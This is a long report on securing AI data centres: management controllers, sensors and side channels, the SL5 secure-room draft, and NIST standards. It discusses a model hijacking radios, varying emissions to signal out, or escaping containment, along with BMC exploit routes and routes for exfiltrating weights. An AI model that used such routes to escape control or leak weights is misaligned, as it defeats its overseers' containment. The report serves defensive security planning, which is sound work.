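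The DGX GB200, a rack (cabinet of servers) with 72 accelerators, draws about 120 kilowatts. Newer racks appear to have similar management hardware. According to Lenovo Press' *Lenovo NVIDIA GB300 NVL72 Rack Scale AI*, servers in the GB300 version have a management controller card with its own network port. NVIDIA also lists a controller with a network port for its Vera Rubin rack.

### Inside the server

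The rack's servers are flat units called trays. Each of the 18 compute trays holds two general-purpose processors and four accelerators. Another nine trays hold the switches that link the accelerators.

Each compute tray has six network cards. Four carry data between racks while a model trains or runs. The other two connect the tray to storage and to the network that administrators use to set it up. These two have their own processors, so they are small computers themselves.

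Many small sensors measure the temperature of chips, drives and circuit boards, along with voltage, current and power. Liquid cools the processors and accelerators, and fans cool everything else. The tray also has leak sensors on its internal pipes and on the metal plates that carry heat away from the chips. The management controller (BMC) reads the tray's sensors, so they don't need network connections of their own.

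A compute tray has three baseboard management controllers (BMCs), one for the tray and one for each of the two more complex network cards. Each switch tray has one, so a single rack has 63. Two switches at the top of the rack connect the BMCs to a management network.

NVIDIA describes seven separate networks for an installation. One gives the head node, the computer from which administrators run the whole system, access to the BMCs, power units and switches. Another connects the head node to the operator's ordinary company network, or to the internet if the operator allows it. The management network's isolation from these outside networks therefore depends on the head node.

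The operator's administrators usually maintain all this equipment, with updates and spare parts from the manufacturer. NVIDIA advises that only qualified people service the servers, but it also publishes a service manual with instructions for customers who replace parts such as power supplies themselves (NVIDIA, 2025).

### The rack and the hall

Eight power shelves in each rack turn the building's alternating current into low-voltage direct current. They report their voltage, current, power, temperature and fan speed over the management network.

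Coolant distribution units circulate the cooling liquid and measure its temperature and pressure. Leak sensors sit beside the pipes and inside the racks, and some are ropes that detect liquid anywhere along their length. In NVIDIA's design, the customer's building management system reads the leak sensors outside the trays. The customer or a contractor supplies that system, which is part of the operational technology (OT).

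The building system and the servers' management software exchange readings and alarms through a shared message server. If the building system detects a leak in a rack, it cuts the rack's power, closes its coolant valves and notifies the management software. NVIDIA recommends a firewall and encryption at the message server to keep the two sides' traffic separate. This design still deliberately connects the cooling plant to the software that controls the servers. A false leak alarm could interrupt work but would not by itself release any data.

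In NVIDIA's example, one reading and its label take up about 100 bytes. A hall that produced 1,000 such readings every five seconds would generate about 630 gigabytes a year, more than 12 times what RAND would allow over the network at SL4 for a one-terabyte model. If a cooling contractor wanted live data off site, the operator would have to send summaries or exempt this traffic from the cap, but an exemption would leave a route out of the data centre that the cap doesn't limit.

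NVIDIA's guide lists no cameras, badge readers or fire detectors. It requires a room that only trained or instructed people can enter, using a tool, a lock and key or some other means of security. A badge reader would meet that requirement but is not necessary. For the building, NVIDIA points to general facility standards such as the Uptime Institute's Tier 3.

A large data centre almost certainly has cameras, badge readers and fire detectors, but how they connect is less certain. Cameras and badge readers often share a security network, and the security team, the landlord or a contractor maintains them. Fire detectors, which sense smoke or heat, usually report to their own alarm panel, which may pass alarms on to the building management system. Specialist contractors commonly inspect the detectors.

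### Offices and control rooms

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list most of the devices in this section as possible means of surveillance. No manual for an AI rack covers them, and each developer chooses its own.

Ordinary monitors have no sensors, but some monitors have a camera and microphone. Control-room displays may show camera feeds and server status, so a view of the screens could reveal a good deal about both. Conference equipment captures sound and images and usually connects to the office network. The company's IT staff or an audiovisual contractor maintains it, along with room controllers such as Crestron's.

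Phones contain microphones, cameras and motion sensors, and employees often own and update their phones themselves. Phones can also connect through a mobile network, which the developer does not run or monitor. An outbound bandwidth limit does not cover traffic on that network.

In the table, "documented" means that NVIDIA's manuals describe the device and its connection. Who maintains it is mostly a matter of common practice.

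| Device | What it senses | Usual network | Usual maintainer | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management controller | Collects the server's temperature, power, fan and leak readings | Management | Server administrators | Documented |
| Network cards | Their own temperature | Training, storage and management | Server administrators | Documented |
| Sensors and fans in the server | Temperature, voltage, current, fan speed, leaks | None of their own | Server administrators or manufacturer | Documented |
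| Power shelves | Voltage, current, power, temperature, fan speed | Management | Server administrators | Documented |
| Coolant units and leak detectors outside the trays | Coolant temperature and pressure, liquid | Building (OT) | Facilities team or contractor | Documented |
| Cameras | Pictures, sometimes sound | Security | Security team, landlord or contractor | Assumed |
| Badge readers | Cards, sometimes PINs or fingerprints | Security | Security team, landlord or contractor | Assumed |
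| Fire detectors | Smoke or heat | Separate alarm system | Specialist contractor | Assumed |
| Displays | Usually nothing | Through a computer, or office | IT staff | Assumed |
| Conference equipment | Sound and pictures | Office | IT staff or contractor | Assumed |
| Phones | Sound, pictures, movement | Mobile or office wireless | Employees or IT staff | Assumed |

### Are there microphones in the servers or the hall?

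The ultrasound and laser experiments are relevant inside a data hall only if the hall contains microphones. NVIDIA's description of the rack's hardware doesn't list any, and a server has no obvious use for one. NVIDIA lists temperature, voltage, current and power among the readings from the rack's processors, drives, power supplies and leak detectors, but not sound.

NVIDIA cautions that the list is only indicative, because readings vary with the hardware and its firmware (the built-in software that runs a device). Somebody could also have added or altered a part before delivery, and a manual wouldn't show it. Still, AI servers probably don't normally contain microphones, and anyone who says they do should be able to name the component.

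The data hall may also contain microphones. Some security cameras have them, door intercoms need them, and technicians may bring in phones and headsets. No public document shows whether a particular AI data centre has microphones in its halls, but the operator can find out by inspecting the equipment.

Every tray contains temperature sensors. Tu and colleagues showed that electromagnetic interference can change the readings of such sensors in other products. False readings can affect cooling and may cause a shutdown, but this is far from giving an attacker access to the weights.

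### Why the server's defences miss the management controller

Administrators use a baseboard management controller (BMC) to restart, repair or update a server remotely. The BMC has to work when the server has crashed, so it cannot depend on the server's operating system. It has its own operating system, firmware and network address, according to TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026).

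Security software on the server runs under the server's operating system and generally cannot see what happens on the controller. The controller also has a separate network port, so tools that monitor the server's main connections may miss its traffic. The controller can change the server's startup settings and replace its firmware, so an attacker who takes over the controller can weaken the server's defences before they start, and may remain after the operator reinstalls the operating system or replaces the disks.

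In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a July 2026 draft for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Guo and Tomlinson count threats to firmware among the most significant for AI data centres. For baseboard management controllers (BMCs), they list leaked credentials, remote takeover through insecure interfaces, attacks on the controller's memory, and attackers moving from the controller into the server. The draft leaves the building and its operational technology (OT) to a separate project.

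NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* is the single source for all four dangers. NVIDIA's security researchers examined a firmware package common in data centre servers, found 18 vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for nine. From the baseboard management controller, they got into the server's operating system without a user's password and found that its disk was not encrypted. NVIDIA worked with the firmware's supplier, which could then fix the flaws for its customers.

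The NIST draft therefore gives official support to NVIDIA's findings but adds no separate evidence. The tests are good evidence that a widely used controller can have serious flaws, but they did not involve stealing a model and cannot show how many AI data centres still run unpatched firmware.

### Isolating the controllers

Guo and Tomlinson suggest general remedies, including a hardware root of trust, a component that verifies software before it runs, and checks on every user and device instead of automatic trust inside the network. They propose nothing specifically for BMCs. NVIDIA's advice is more concrete:

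- put the controllers on an isolated network and never expose them to the internet
- install firmware updates quickly
- log changes to firmware, settings and logins
- ask suppliers how they build and test the firmware
- insist on standard protections against memory attacks

The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) also recommends isolation and places the management network in the most heavily protected class. It argues that a compromise there can spread across a whole cluster. That seems right, because the 63 controllers in one rack are mostly of a few models, so a flaw in one is likely to exist in many others.

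In August 2026, the security company runZero announced more than a dozen new flaws in baseboard management controllers (BMCs) from several manufacturers, according to TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers*. Its scans found about 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet despite this advice. That figure covers servers of every kind, so it doesn't show how often AI developers leave theirs exposed.

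The controllers' ports on the DGX GB200 run at one gigabit per second, fast enough to carry a full set of weights in hours. The controller's small processor might be slower than the port, and a thief would still need access to the weights and a connection from the management network to the outside. Readings and commands need far less capacity than the port offers, so an operator could probably cap traffic leaving the management network very tightly without disrupting normal operation.

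If the weights are also encrypted so that only the accelerator can decrypt them, as the SL5 draft proposes, an attacker who moved from the controller into the rest of the server could not read them. This protection is weaker if the attacker can tamper with the accelerator's own firmware through the management system.

Outsiders must first reach the management network, which some administrators can already access for their jobs. Guo and Tomlinson also class autonomous AI agents as insiders, which suggests that developers should be cautious about giving an agent the credentials for the controllers of the servers it runs on. None of the tests described here involved a model trying to take over a controller.

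### What Eclypsium and NVIDIA demonstrated

On 29 October 2026, the security company Eclypsium published research with NVIDIA on attacks against the hardware and software that an AI model runs on. Garland (2026), in *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure*, writes that the companies showed how such an attack could affect a model's reasoning while going undetected by traditional security controls.

Geller (2026) explains in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that an attacker can change how a model behaves by tampering with the computers that run it. The attacker does not need to retrain the model or trick it with a question. A small change might, for example, make a coding model favour insecure software. CNN journalist Lyngaas (2026) reports in *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* that altered systems could give users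 faulty and dangerous answers.

Eclypsium lists management processors, such as BMCs, among the layers that control a running model, along with memory controllers and other firmware. But Geller describes the host machine, with its operating system and drivers, as the easiest target. So the research gives more reason to worry about everything beneath the model than about BMCs in particular.

It also concerns sabotage, not theft. Someone who can change weights in a computer's memory may well be able to read them too. A limit on outbound data would hinder copying, but it would not stop the model from giving altered answers.

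Eclypsium sells products in this area, including tools that list the components and firmware in AI infrastructure, so it gains if customers take the threat seriously. NVIDIA's part in the work makes the findings somewhat more credible, because they reflect on the kind of equipment NVIDIA sells. However, the two companies are connected, as Eclypsium (2025) announced in December 2025 that it had joined NVIDIA's support programme for start-ups.

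### What CM-8 requires

An operator cannot update or isolate a device it does not know about. Control CM-8 in NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, requires an organisation to keep an accurate list of all the components in a system, in enough detail to track them. The organisation decides what to record about each component and how often to review the list. The list must not count a component twice or include one assigned to another system.

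NIST's strictest standard set of controls also requires staff to update the list of components whenever they install or remove one, use automated tools to look for unauthorised components, and record on the list who is responsible for each item. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends this set of controls as a starting point for AI data centres.

A CM-8 inventory of the DGX GB200 could satisfy an assessor even if it listed each tray as a single item and omitted the three controllers inside it, provided the organisation had chosen a low level of detail. A thorough inventory would include the BMCs and their firmware.

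Automated searches can also miss devices. A network scan can find an unfamiliar camera on the network, but not a device that never connects to it, such as a recorder that only stores sound.

### Devices that belong to someone else

CM-8 applies to components "within the system", and the organisation decides where the system ends. If the system includes only the servers, their storage and their networks, its inventory will leave out the coolant units and cameras a few metres away. Those devices may be listed in another system's inventory, or in none that the security team sees. A simple smoke detector or leak-sensing rope may not count as a component, because CM-8 deals with information technology.

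Similar devices can easily end up under different teams. In NVIDIA's cooling design, a leak sensor inside a tray reports to the server's BMC, while one on a pipe outside reports to the customer's building management system. Server administrators probably look after the first, and a facilities team the second. Facilities records may well list the maintenance date of every pump and valve but not which firmware its controller runs or who can log in to it remotely.

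In a leased data centre, the landlord may own the cooling plant, cameras and door locks, and the tenant may have no right to examine them or receive their network details. The landlord may rely on a contractor who replaces a faulty camera with a different model, perhaps one with a microphone, without telling the tenant's security team. This can happen without anyone breaking CM-8, because each organisation is responsible only for its own system.

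A developer can deal with some of this in its contracts by asking the landlord for a list of devices in and around the hall, notice before anyone replaces one, and a record of every outside connection. The list should state whether each device has a camera, microphone or radio and which networks it can reach. Some landlords will refuse, especially where several tenants share the same plant. The developer then has to treat the building's network as untrusted and keep its own servers off it, or find a building it can control.

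## The Security Level 5 draft and the secure-room rules it borrows

A developer that controls its building can decide which devices go into it. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues includes rules for that decision. Most of the draft's physical rules are adapted from those for rooms where US officials handle highly classified information. The rules would remove many of the microphones, cameras and radios described so far, but they would leave other sensors in place, and the draft has little guidance of its own on those.

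### Authors, target and status

Six people wrote the draft for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that began in March 2025. Lisa Thiergart leads the group with Philip Reiner, who heads the Institute for Security and Technology in the United States. About 100 people take part in its technical work, including engineers from AI companies, government security specialists and data centre operators. The draft's acknowledgements list senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency (NSA). Being listed does not mean that a person endorses the draft or that their company will follow it.

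The task force wants US AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029. The draft gives a company six months to switch to SL5 after deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months, and the institute's profile *Lisa Thiergart* gives one to three months. A company could meet any of these deadlines only if it had already built the rooms and ordered suitable hardware, so version 0.1 of the draft, dated March 2026, concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

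The draft is an overlay, a document that adapts an existing catalogue of security controls to a particular setting. It adapts NIST's Special Publication 800-53, the catalogue that contains CM-8, and covers only some of the controls. The full version will build on Impact Level 6, a US Defense Department standard for classified cloud systems. Until then, a developer aiming for SL5 would also need most of the controls in existing high-security standards.

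Version 0.1 appears to be the latest public version as of early December 2026. NIST (2026) included Thiergart's talk on the overlay in the July agenda for its workshop on AI data centre security, alongside talks on a RAND standard for SL3 and a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A workshop talk is well short of official adoption. According to MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, Thiergart's team is building mock SL5 data centres in coordination with leading AI companies. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably be automating AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

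### What the older rules protect against

ICD 705 is a 2010 directive from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence on rooms for highly classified information. Its technical standards cover walls, doors, alarms, sound and electronic emissions. The standards make it hard to enter a room unnoticed, or to learn what is happening inside without entering.

The walls, floor and ceiling must form a continuous barrier, even where pipes and ducts pass through. They must also meet the directive's Sound Group 3 or 4. At Sound Group 3, a person outside may faintly hear loud speech but cannot understand it, and Sound Group 4 is stricter. Both groups are defined by what a person can hear unaided, so they are a weaker guide to what someone with good equipment could recover.

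The draft cites a 1992 US government memorandum for TEMPEST protection. Radio shielding keeps electromagnetic signals from leaving the room. Power conditioning smooths the electricity supply so that someone measuring the power line outside cannot work out what the equipment is doing. The memorandum's title refers to laboratory tests of emissions, which suggests it is more useful for measuring leaks than for designing a server hall. Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled which class of TEMPEST protection their rooms need.

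NSA 94-106 is a specification for enclosures that block radio waves. The draft cites it for an attenuation of 100 decibels between 1 kilohertz and 10 gigahertz, a range that includes Bluetooth, most Wi-Fi and most mobile phone signals. Each 10 decibels cuts a signal's power to a tenth, so the fraction that gets through is:

10^(−100/10) = 10^(−10), or one ten-billionth

Signal power falls with the square of distance, so an eavesdropper who could pick up an unshielded machine from 1 kilometre would, in theory, have to come within 1 centimetre of the shielded one. The coating that Foo Kune and colleagues put on a webcam was equivalent to about 40 decibels of shielding.

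Cables that leave a secure room need protection as well. A 2015 US government instruction, CNSSI 7003, describes protected distribution systems, which run cables through hardened pipes fitted with alarms so that nobody can tap the cables unnoticed. Ordinary secure rooms need this only for unencrypted traffic. The SL5 draft extends this requirement to all traffic that the machines holding the weights send out of a Red Zone, including encrypted traffic. This gives some protection if a hostile state has found a flaw in the encryption.

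A developer would not have to adopt all of ICD 705. Thiergart and colleagues say that which rules to adopt depends on whether the developer is mainly worried about theft of weights and keys, or also about sabotage, models acting on their own and theft of algorithmic insights. They do not specify which rules address which threat. Soundproofing seems to matter mostly for protecting insights, because a terabyte of weights is too much data to read aloud.

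### Red Zones, Black Zones and Weight Enclaves

The draft places everything on an SL5 Network that has no connection to outside networks. All of the network's hardware, and every place where people use it, must be in a Red Zone, a room that meets the selected ICD 705 rules. Red Zones can be in different cities, linked by encrypted connections. A research office in San Francisco could be a Red Zone. A Black Zone, an area with no network path to the protected information, can be in the same building as a Red Zone.

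Weight Enclaves inside the Red Zones contain the machines that work directly on the weights to train, fine-tune, and run models and to support research into their inner workings. These machines run only code that the developer has tested and cryptographically signed, and nobody may write and run code on them interactively. Research experiments that a model designs and runs take place in confined environments elsewhere on the SL5 Network. A researcher can therefore work in a Red Zone office that contains no weights.

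Each enclave has to fit in a single building. Enclaves in different buildings may not be connected directly over a network, and any transfer above the outbound bandwidth limit has to travel on encrypted storage devices. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this could rule out training one model across several sites.

This layout reduces the number of peripheral devices near the weights, because offices, meeting rooms and most research computers can be elsewhere. The draft does not settle how far away they must be, or whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building. An enclave in its own rack would still share air, a power supply and probably cooling with everything else in the hall.

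The definition of a Black Zone works less well for speech. An executive conference room with no terminal has no network path to the weights, so it could count as a Black Zone even if people discuss unpublished research there. The draft defines Red Zones as places where protected information may be "processed or stored", whereas the US rules for secure rooms also cover places where people discuss it. RAND describes algorithmic insights as distributed across code, documents, communications and people, which makes them far harder to contain than weights. A developer worried about leaking insights would have to add meeting rooms to the plan.

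### Which rule addresses which exposure

| Rule for Red Zones | Exposure it addresses | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| No microphones or video conferencing | Eavesdropping, and false speech injected by ultrasound or laser | Microphones inside equipment that nobody has checked |
| No cameras | Intruders watching staff and screens | Guards may have no pictures from inside |
| No wireless equipment | Hijacked Bluetooth devices, and phones with their own connection | Radios that staff have switched off but not removed |
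| No windows | Lasers, and people reading screens from outside | Lines of sight inside the building |
| Continuous soundproof walls | Speech leaking out, and ultrasound coming in | Conversations held elsewhere |
| Radio shielding and power conditioning | Leakage through emissions and power lines | Gaps around pipes and cables |
| Two authorised people present | An insider planting or altering a device | Two insiders working together |
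| Inspection of hardware | Parts altered before delivery | Weaknesses in the normal design |

The ban on microphones is probably the most useful of these rules for the effort it takes. It removes the target of both the ultrasound and the laser experiments, and nobody has to know which frequencies or colours of light a given microphone responds to. If staff miss a microphone, the walls and the lack of windows still protect it, at least from an attacker outside.

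If a safety code requires a window, the window must not open and must be shielded against light and radio waves. The draft does not specify which wavelengths of light the shielding must block. They should include infrared, since microphones respond to it.

Staff can comply with the wireless rule by physically removing a radio or by disabling it. Removal is safer because software may be able to switch a disabled radio back on, depending on how staff disabled it, and an intruder or a misaligned model might control that software. Many laptops and some monitors contain radios, so buying equipment without them is likely to be easier than removing them later.

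The camera rule is harder to interpret because Thiergart and colleagues list cameras under "collaborative computing devices", a NIST term for conferencing equipment and similar devices, and it is unclear whether a fixed security camera on a separate network counts. If it does, the guards lose a source of evidence like the footage in the OpenAI case, though a developer could still put cameras in the corridors outside a Red Zone. Inside the zone, the developer would depend on alarms, entry logs and the second person in the room.

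Most of these measures work on signals in both directions, although the older rules were written mainly to stop signals from getting out. Radio shielding that contains a server's emissions should also weaken interference aimed at its temperature sensors. Power conditioning is less certain to help, because the interference that Jiang and colleagues sent through ground wiring got past ordinary power regulators.

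### Clearances, escorts and the second person

The draft sorts staff into five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5. Only SenL-5 staff, the custodians of the weights, may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be there at all times. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers' technicians, needs a SenL-5 staff member beside them throughout, and the operator logs what they do.

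A second person makes it much harder to hide a recorder behind a television or swap a cable unnoticed. The escort rule also covers contractors who service coolant pumps, though an escort who knows nothing about pumps may not recognise a part that does not belong. NIST suggests rotating the people who jointly approve sensitive operations to make collusion less likely, and rotating escorts would make sense for the same reason.

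These rules suit a server hall better than a research office. Anyone who uses the SL5 Network has to sit in a Red Zone, so a laboratory with hundreds of researchers would have to clear most of them at SenL-5 or escort them all day. SenL-5 is meant for a few custodians, and clearing hundreds of people at that level would defeat much of its purpose. A separate task force document defines the levels and may resolve this, but the draft does not.

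Vetting has limits too. Candidates at every level fill in a disclosure form modelled on the one for US government clearances, and those at the top two levels also have interviews. The company repeats the checks every 13 months at SenL-5 and every 18 months at SenL-1. But it can use only sources lawfully open to private employers, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that these are good enough against a hostile state. They also question how much staff monitoring California and Illinois privacy laws allow.

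None of this restrains a model. The rules that are useful against a model limit what equipment the room contains and what signals can leave it.

### Inspections and inventories

Staff should inspect critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, with methods that include X-rays, materials analysis and electrical tests. The developer should also test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. These inspections could find a microphone altered during manufacture, like those studied in *SenTrojan*, but not an out-of-band vulnerability in an ordinary microphone or thermometer, because nobody has tampered with the device. The developer also decides which hardware is critical, and may well leave out monitors and leak detectors.

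The draft's own firmware rules concern accelerators, which must reject any firmware that their manufacturer has not signed, even if an attacker completely controls the server around them. That would help against an attacker using a compromised baseboard management controller (BMC) to tamper with the accelerator. For checking how other components start up, the draft refers readers to an existing US standard for national security systems. The 63 BMCs in a DGX GB200 rack would fall under that standard, with no extra rule for SL5.

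The draft asks for an inventory of suppliers. For each direct supplier that might present a cybersecurity risk, the developer records the contract, what the supplier provides, which systems use it and how critical those systems are. The inventory would show who sold the developer its cameras and leak detectors, but not where each device is, what it can sense or which network it is on.

Those details belong in a component inventory, which NIST control CM-8 covers, and in rules on what sensors may collect, which SC-42 covers. The draft adds no guidance on either. Because it is a partial overlay, the base controls still apply, but the draft does not help a developer decide whether a smoke detector counts as a component.

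### Sensors that stay in the room

Red Zones need their own sensors. ICD 705 requires alarm sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside. Someone must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes if the protected material is locked in approved containers, or within 5 minutes if it is out in the open. The 5-minute limit presumably applies to a running server, since it can't be locked in a safe while it operates.

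Every entrance also has a vestibule with two interlocking doors, identity checks, and sensors that detect a second person following the first. The servers still contain temperature and leak sensors, and safety codes usually require fire detectors.

Keeping motion detectors while banning microphones and cameras is reasonable. A simple motion detector registers movement but doesn't record images or speech, so its output is of little use to a thief who wants weights or insights. Its failures still matter, because a missed intruder gets more time in the room and repeated false alarms may lead guards to take the next one less seriously.

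The review by Xiao and colleagues shows that many kinds of sensor respond to signals outside their specification, which is a reason to check these devices. Thiergart and colleagues give no guidance on choosing or testing alarm sensors to account for this.

### How much shielding a rack needs

Besides a shielded room, the draft requires enclosures that meet the NSA specification, or an equivalent, around the racks in Weight Enclaves that process protected models. It reasons that hostile states can extract sensitive information from electromagnetic emissions, and that an advanced model might deliberately vary its machines' emissions to send a message. The draft cites no experiment for the second possibility, but the enclosure requirement is one of the few physical rules that Thiergart and colleagues justify partly by what a model might do.

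The Security Level 5 draft leaves open whether racks need the full 100 decibels. By the same square law, 60 decibels would force an eavesdropper who could otherwise listen from 1 kilometre away to come within 1 metre, which may be enough if guards control the surrounding space. Attenuation from the rack and the room also adds up, so a 60-decibel rack in a 40-decibel room would in theory match the full specification.

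Shielding a rack will probably work less well in practice. A DGX GB200 rack needs openings for coolant pipes, power cables and many data cables. Signals can leave through these gaps, just as interference entered metal equipment in the tests by Tu and colleagues. Technicians also have to open the doors to replace parts. A developer will therefore have to measure the attenuation of the finished rack with everything connected.

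How much to spend on shielding depends partly on the keys, since a faint emission could plausibly leak a key but not a terabyte of data. The draft also requires accelerators to keep their keys in protected storage that the server cannot read. This stops software on the server from copying the keys, but it does not replace shielding, because the keys could still leak through emissions.

### Shared power and cooling

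Thiergart and colleagues also leave open how to isolate power, cooling and fire suppression where Red Zones share them. The law firm WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) states that US data centres attract foreign adversaries partly because they depend on control systems that can be manipulated. It adds that US agencies have warned of state-sponsored attackers gaining access to critical infrastructure networks in preparation for later attacks. Attacks on these control systems chiefly threaten power and cooling, and do not by themselves give anyone access to weights.

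Shared building equipment can still weaken a room's isolation. In NVIDIA's cooling design, the building management system exchanges messages with the server management software. The SL5 draft puts any system with network access to protected information inside a Red Zone. A developer that followed both would have to either bring the building management system into the Red Zone, with clearances and escorts for the people who run it, or cut the connection and lose automatic responses to coolant leaks.

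Another possibility is equipment that lets readings pass in only one direction. Readings sent from the plant to the servers would carry no data out. The building system needs readings from the servers if it is to react to a leak inside one, but data could leave that way too, so traffic in that direction would need a tight limit.

### Who certifies the room

Under the SL5 draft, the company's own chief security officer or site security manager accredits the secure room, whereas a government official accredits a room for classified information. The company's accreditor works for the business that paid for the room and wants to use it. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether such self-certification provides meaningful assurance.

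Feldman, Xiao and Dagher (2026), in *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies*, want the federal government to treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. War on the Rocks (2025) published an argument that these laboratories resemble private nuclear facilities more than pharmaceutical firms, and that light-touch oversight is inadequate for the risk.

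These arguments about who ought to be responsible are not evidence that a chief security officer would approve an insecure room. But the draft makes inconsistency likely, because each company chooses which ICD 705 rules to adopt, decides which hardware is critical and assesses its own compliance. Two companies could both announce that they meet SL5 with quite different rooms.

Outside testing would help more than a certificate from either side. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA carry out quarterly test attacks on strategically important AI systems. The teams would attempt physical break-ins, try to deceive staff, and test what an insider's login makes possible. The companies would then have to quickly fix any critical weaknesses the teams found. Such teams could also look for forgotten microphones and live radios, which an assessor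 reading a plan would miss.

### Cost and research speed

Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report on model weights, argues that no existing facility can both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. Full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars to build. Nevo proposes starting with small pilot sites that run models but do not train them, and having the government own the full-scale ones.

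Companies are unlikely to pay for this on their own, because they bear only part of the harm from theft or hidden sabotage, and a company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not. Nevo proposes developing the tools now and deciding later whether to use them, which would not in itself slow AI progress.

That argument is strong for planning and prototypes but weaker once a company puts SL5 into effect. In her May 2025 talk *Security*, Thiergart said that government clearances were too slow for the AI industry and that strict compartments would reduce productivity too much. She also thought it would be extremely hard to persuade engineers to move to remote data centres. The draft's San Francisco Red Zones are one response to that problem, but its escort rule could also reduce productivity.

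Thiergart also said that no system could contain a superintelligent AI indefinitely, but that strong containment would allow time to find something better. On that view, even an expensive room could be worthwhile if it delayed a model's escape by months.

The essay *implications of the ai security gap* expects SL5 to take a very long time, partly because some components that RAND recommended did not exist. It adds that researchers use an enormous amount of outside software, which SL5 would severely restrict. In a study that drew on seven US security regimes in industries such as nuclear power and health care, RAND cautioned that overly strict requirements could limit innovation and create barriers for small firms.

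Better hardware might eventually make secure rooms less important. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) calls defending weights against top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security, and proposes devices that would enforce the protection themselves. If weights never left such a device unencrypted, nearby microphones and cameras would threaten them even less, though they would still be just as much of a threat to the conversations of the people who design the models.

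It is hard to estimate how much an air gap would reduce productivity. Staff lose convenient access to online tools, which matters more as AI tools improve, but an AI company can run its own models inside the isolated network. *Things I'd suggest to an AI lab CISO* argues that companies can start preparing with little effect on developers. For example, they could lay extra network cables without using them yet, or record which websites employees need, with the employees' consent.

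Most of the device rules are cheap enough to adopt on the same basis. A developer can order servers and desktop computers without radios or microphones, keep phones out of the server hall and choose a hall without windows long before it commits to SL5. Shielded racks and constant escorts cost much more, and Thiergart and colleagues have left the details of those rules the least settled.

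## What general data centre standards and laws leave out

The SL5 rules apply only to developers that choose to follow them. Other data centres follow general security standards, which the US government has begun to adapt to AI. Its main attempt so far is NIST's Special Publication 800-239, the July 2026 draft by Guo and Tomlinson. The draft covers the computers but leaves most of the devices around them to a related project that NIST does not appear to have published yet.

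### Four zones of computers

America's AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's AI strategy, called for new technical standards for high-security AI data centres. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, recommends that NIST's computer security division write such a standard with the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Guo and Tomlinson come from the division and CAISI.

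They start from supercomputers, which resemble AI data centres and for which NIST already has security guidance. They divide an AI data centre into four zones:

- The computing zone contains the servers and accelerators that train and run models, and the fast networks between them.
- The data storage zone holds training data and models.
- The access zone connects the data centre to the outside. It checks who users are, passes their requests to the right servers and moves large files in and out.
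- The management zone is where administrators configure and monitor everything else, partly through the BMCs.

Guo and Tomlinson exclude the site perimeter, the building, the power and cooling systems, the supply chain and personnel, and leave them all to a "correlative initiative". Their recommendations therefore don't cover security cameras or coolant pumps. They use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment, so a reader who skips the introduction could easily think the recommendations cover the whole site.

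### Threats and recommendations

Several of the threats Guo and Tomlinson describe involve stealing a model. Customers who share an accelerator may find remnants of each other's data in its memory. When a company trains one model across several sites, an attacker may be able to intercept the traffic between them. In a distillation attack, the thief asks the model many questions and trains a smaller model on the answers, without accessing the weights.

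Other threats affect reliability. In such large systems, some hardware fails every day or even every hour, and a defective chip can produce wrong results without warning.

Guo and Tomlinson recommend a hardware root of trust, identity checks inside the network, and confidential computing. They also recommend that operators log queries and answers, use AI to screen prompts, and watch for unusual access to data and models. A person should approve critical actions, such as putting a model into production. Training should be able to continue when parts fail, and designers should plan for security and testing from the start.

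This is sensible advice against the most likely thefts, which go through accounts, software and networks. Some of it would also help against an attacker who comes in through a peripheral device. For example, someone who reached the servers' network through a hijacked camera would still have to get past the identity checks.

Guo and Tomlinson describe hostile states tampering with hardware before delivery, but do not recommend inspecting the hardware. They mention side channels mainly as a risk between customers who share equipment, and do not discuss emissions that someone outside the building could pick up. They cover outbound bandwidth limits in one sentence, noting that some high-security data centres can limit the rate of traffic through their gateways. They suggest no figure, whereas RAND proposed a cap for each of its top three security levels.

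### The project on buildings and plant

The comment period on the draft ran from 27 July to 25 September 2026. The July version still appears to be the latest in early December, but ten weeks is not long for NIST to revise a draft after comments close.

NIST has given few details of the related initiative. Guo and Tomlinson write only that a security framework for the entire data centre is "an ongoing effort". NIST's web page for its July workshop, *Securing AI Data Center*, describes the workshop as part of NIST's work on standards and lists building construction, power, and physical and personnel security among the topics. According to the agenda, Tomlinson spoke on an "AI Data Center Security Standard Framework" and chaired the session on operational technology, construction and physical security. That framework is probably the related initiative, or the start of it, but NIST has not confirmed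 this.

NIST can draw on proposals from the session that deal directly with peripheral devices. Luis Cosio of the SL5 group presented AI705, an overlay that adapts the ICD 705 rules for secure rooms to AI data centres and covers emissions. A speaker from the computer maker HPE discussed letting AI agents manage computing, liquid cooling and energy together, which could save power but would also give an AI system more connections to the building's equipment.

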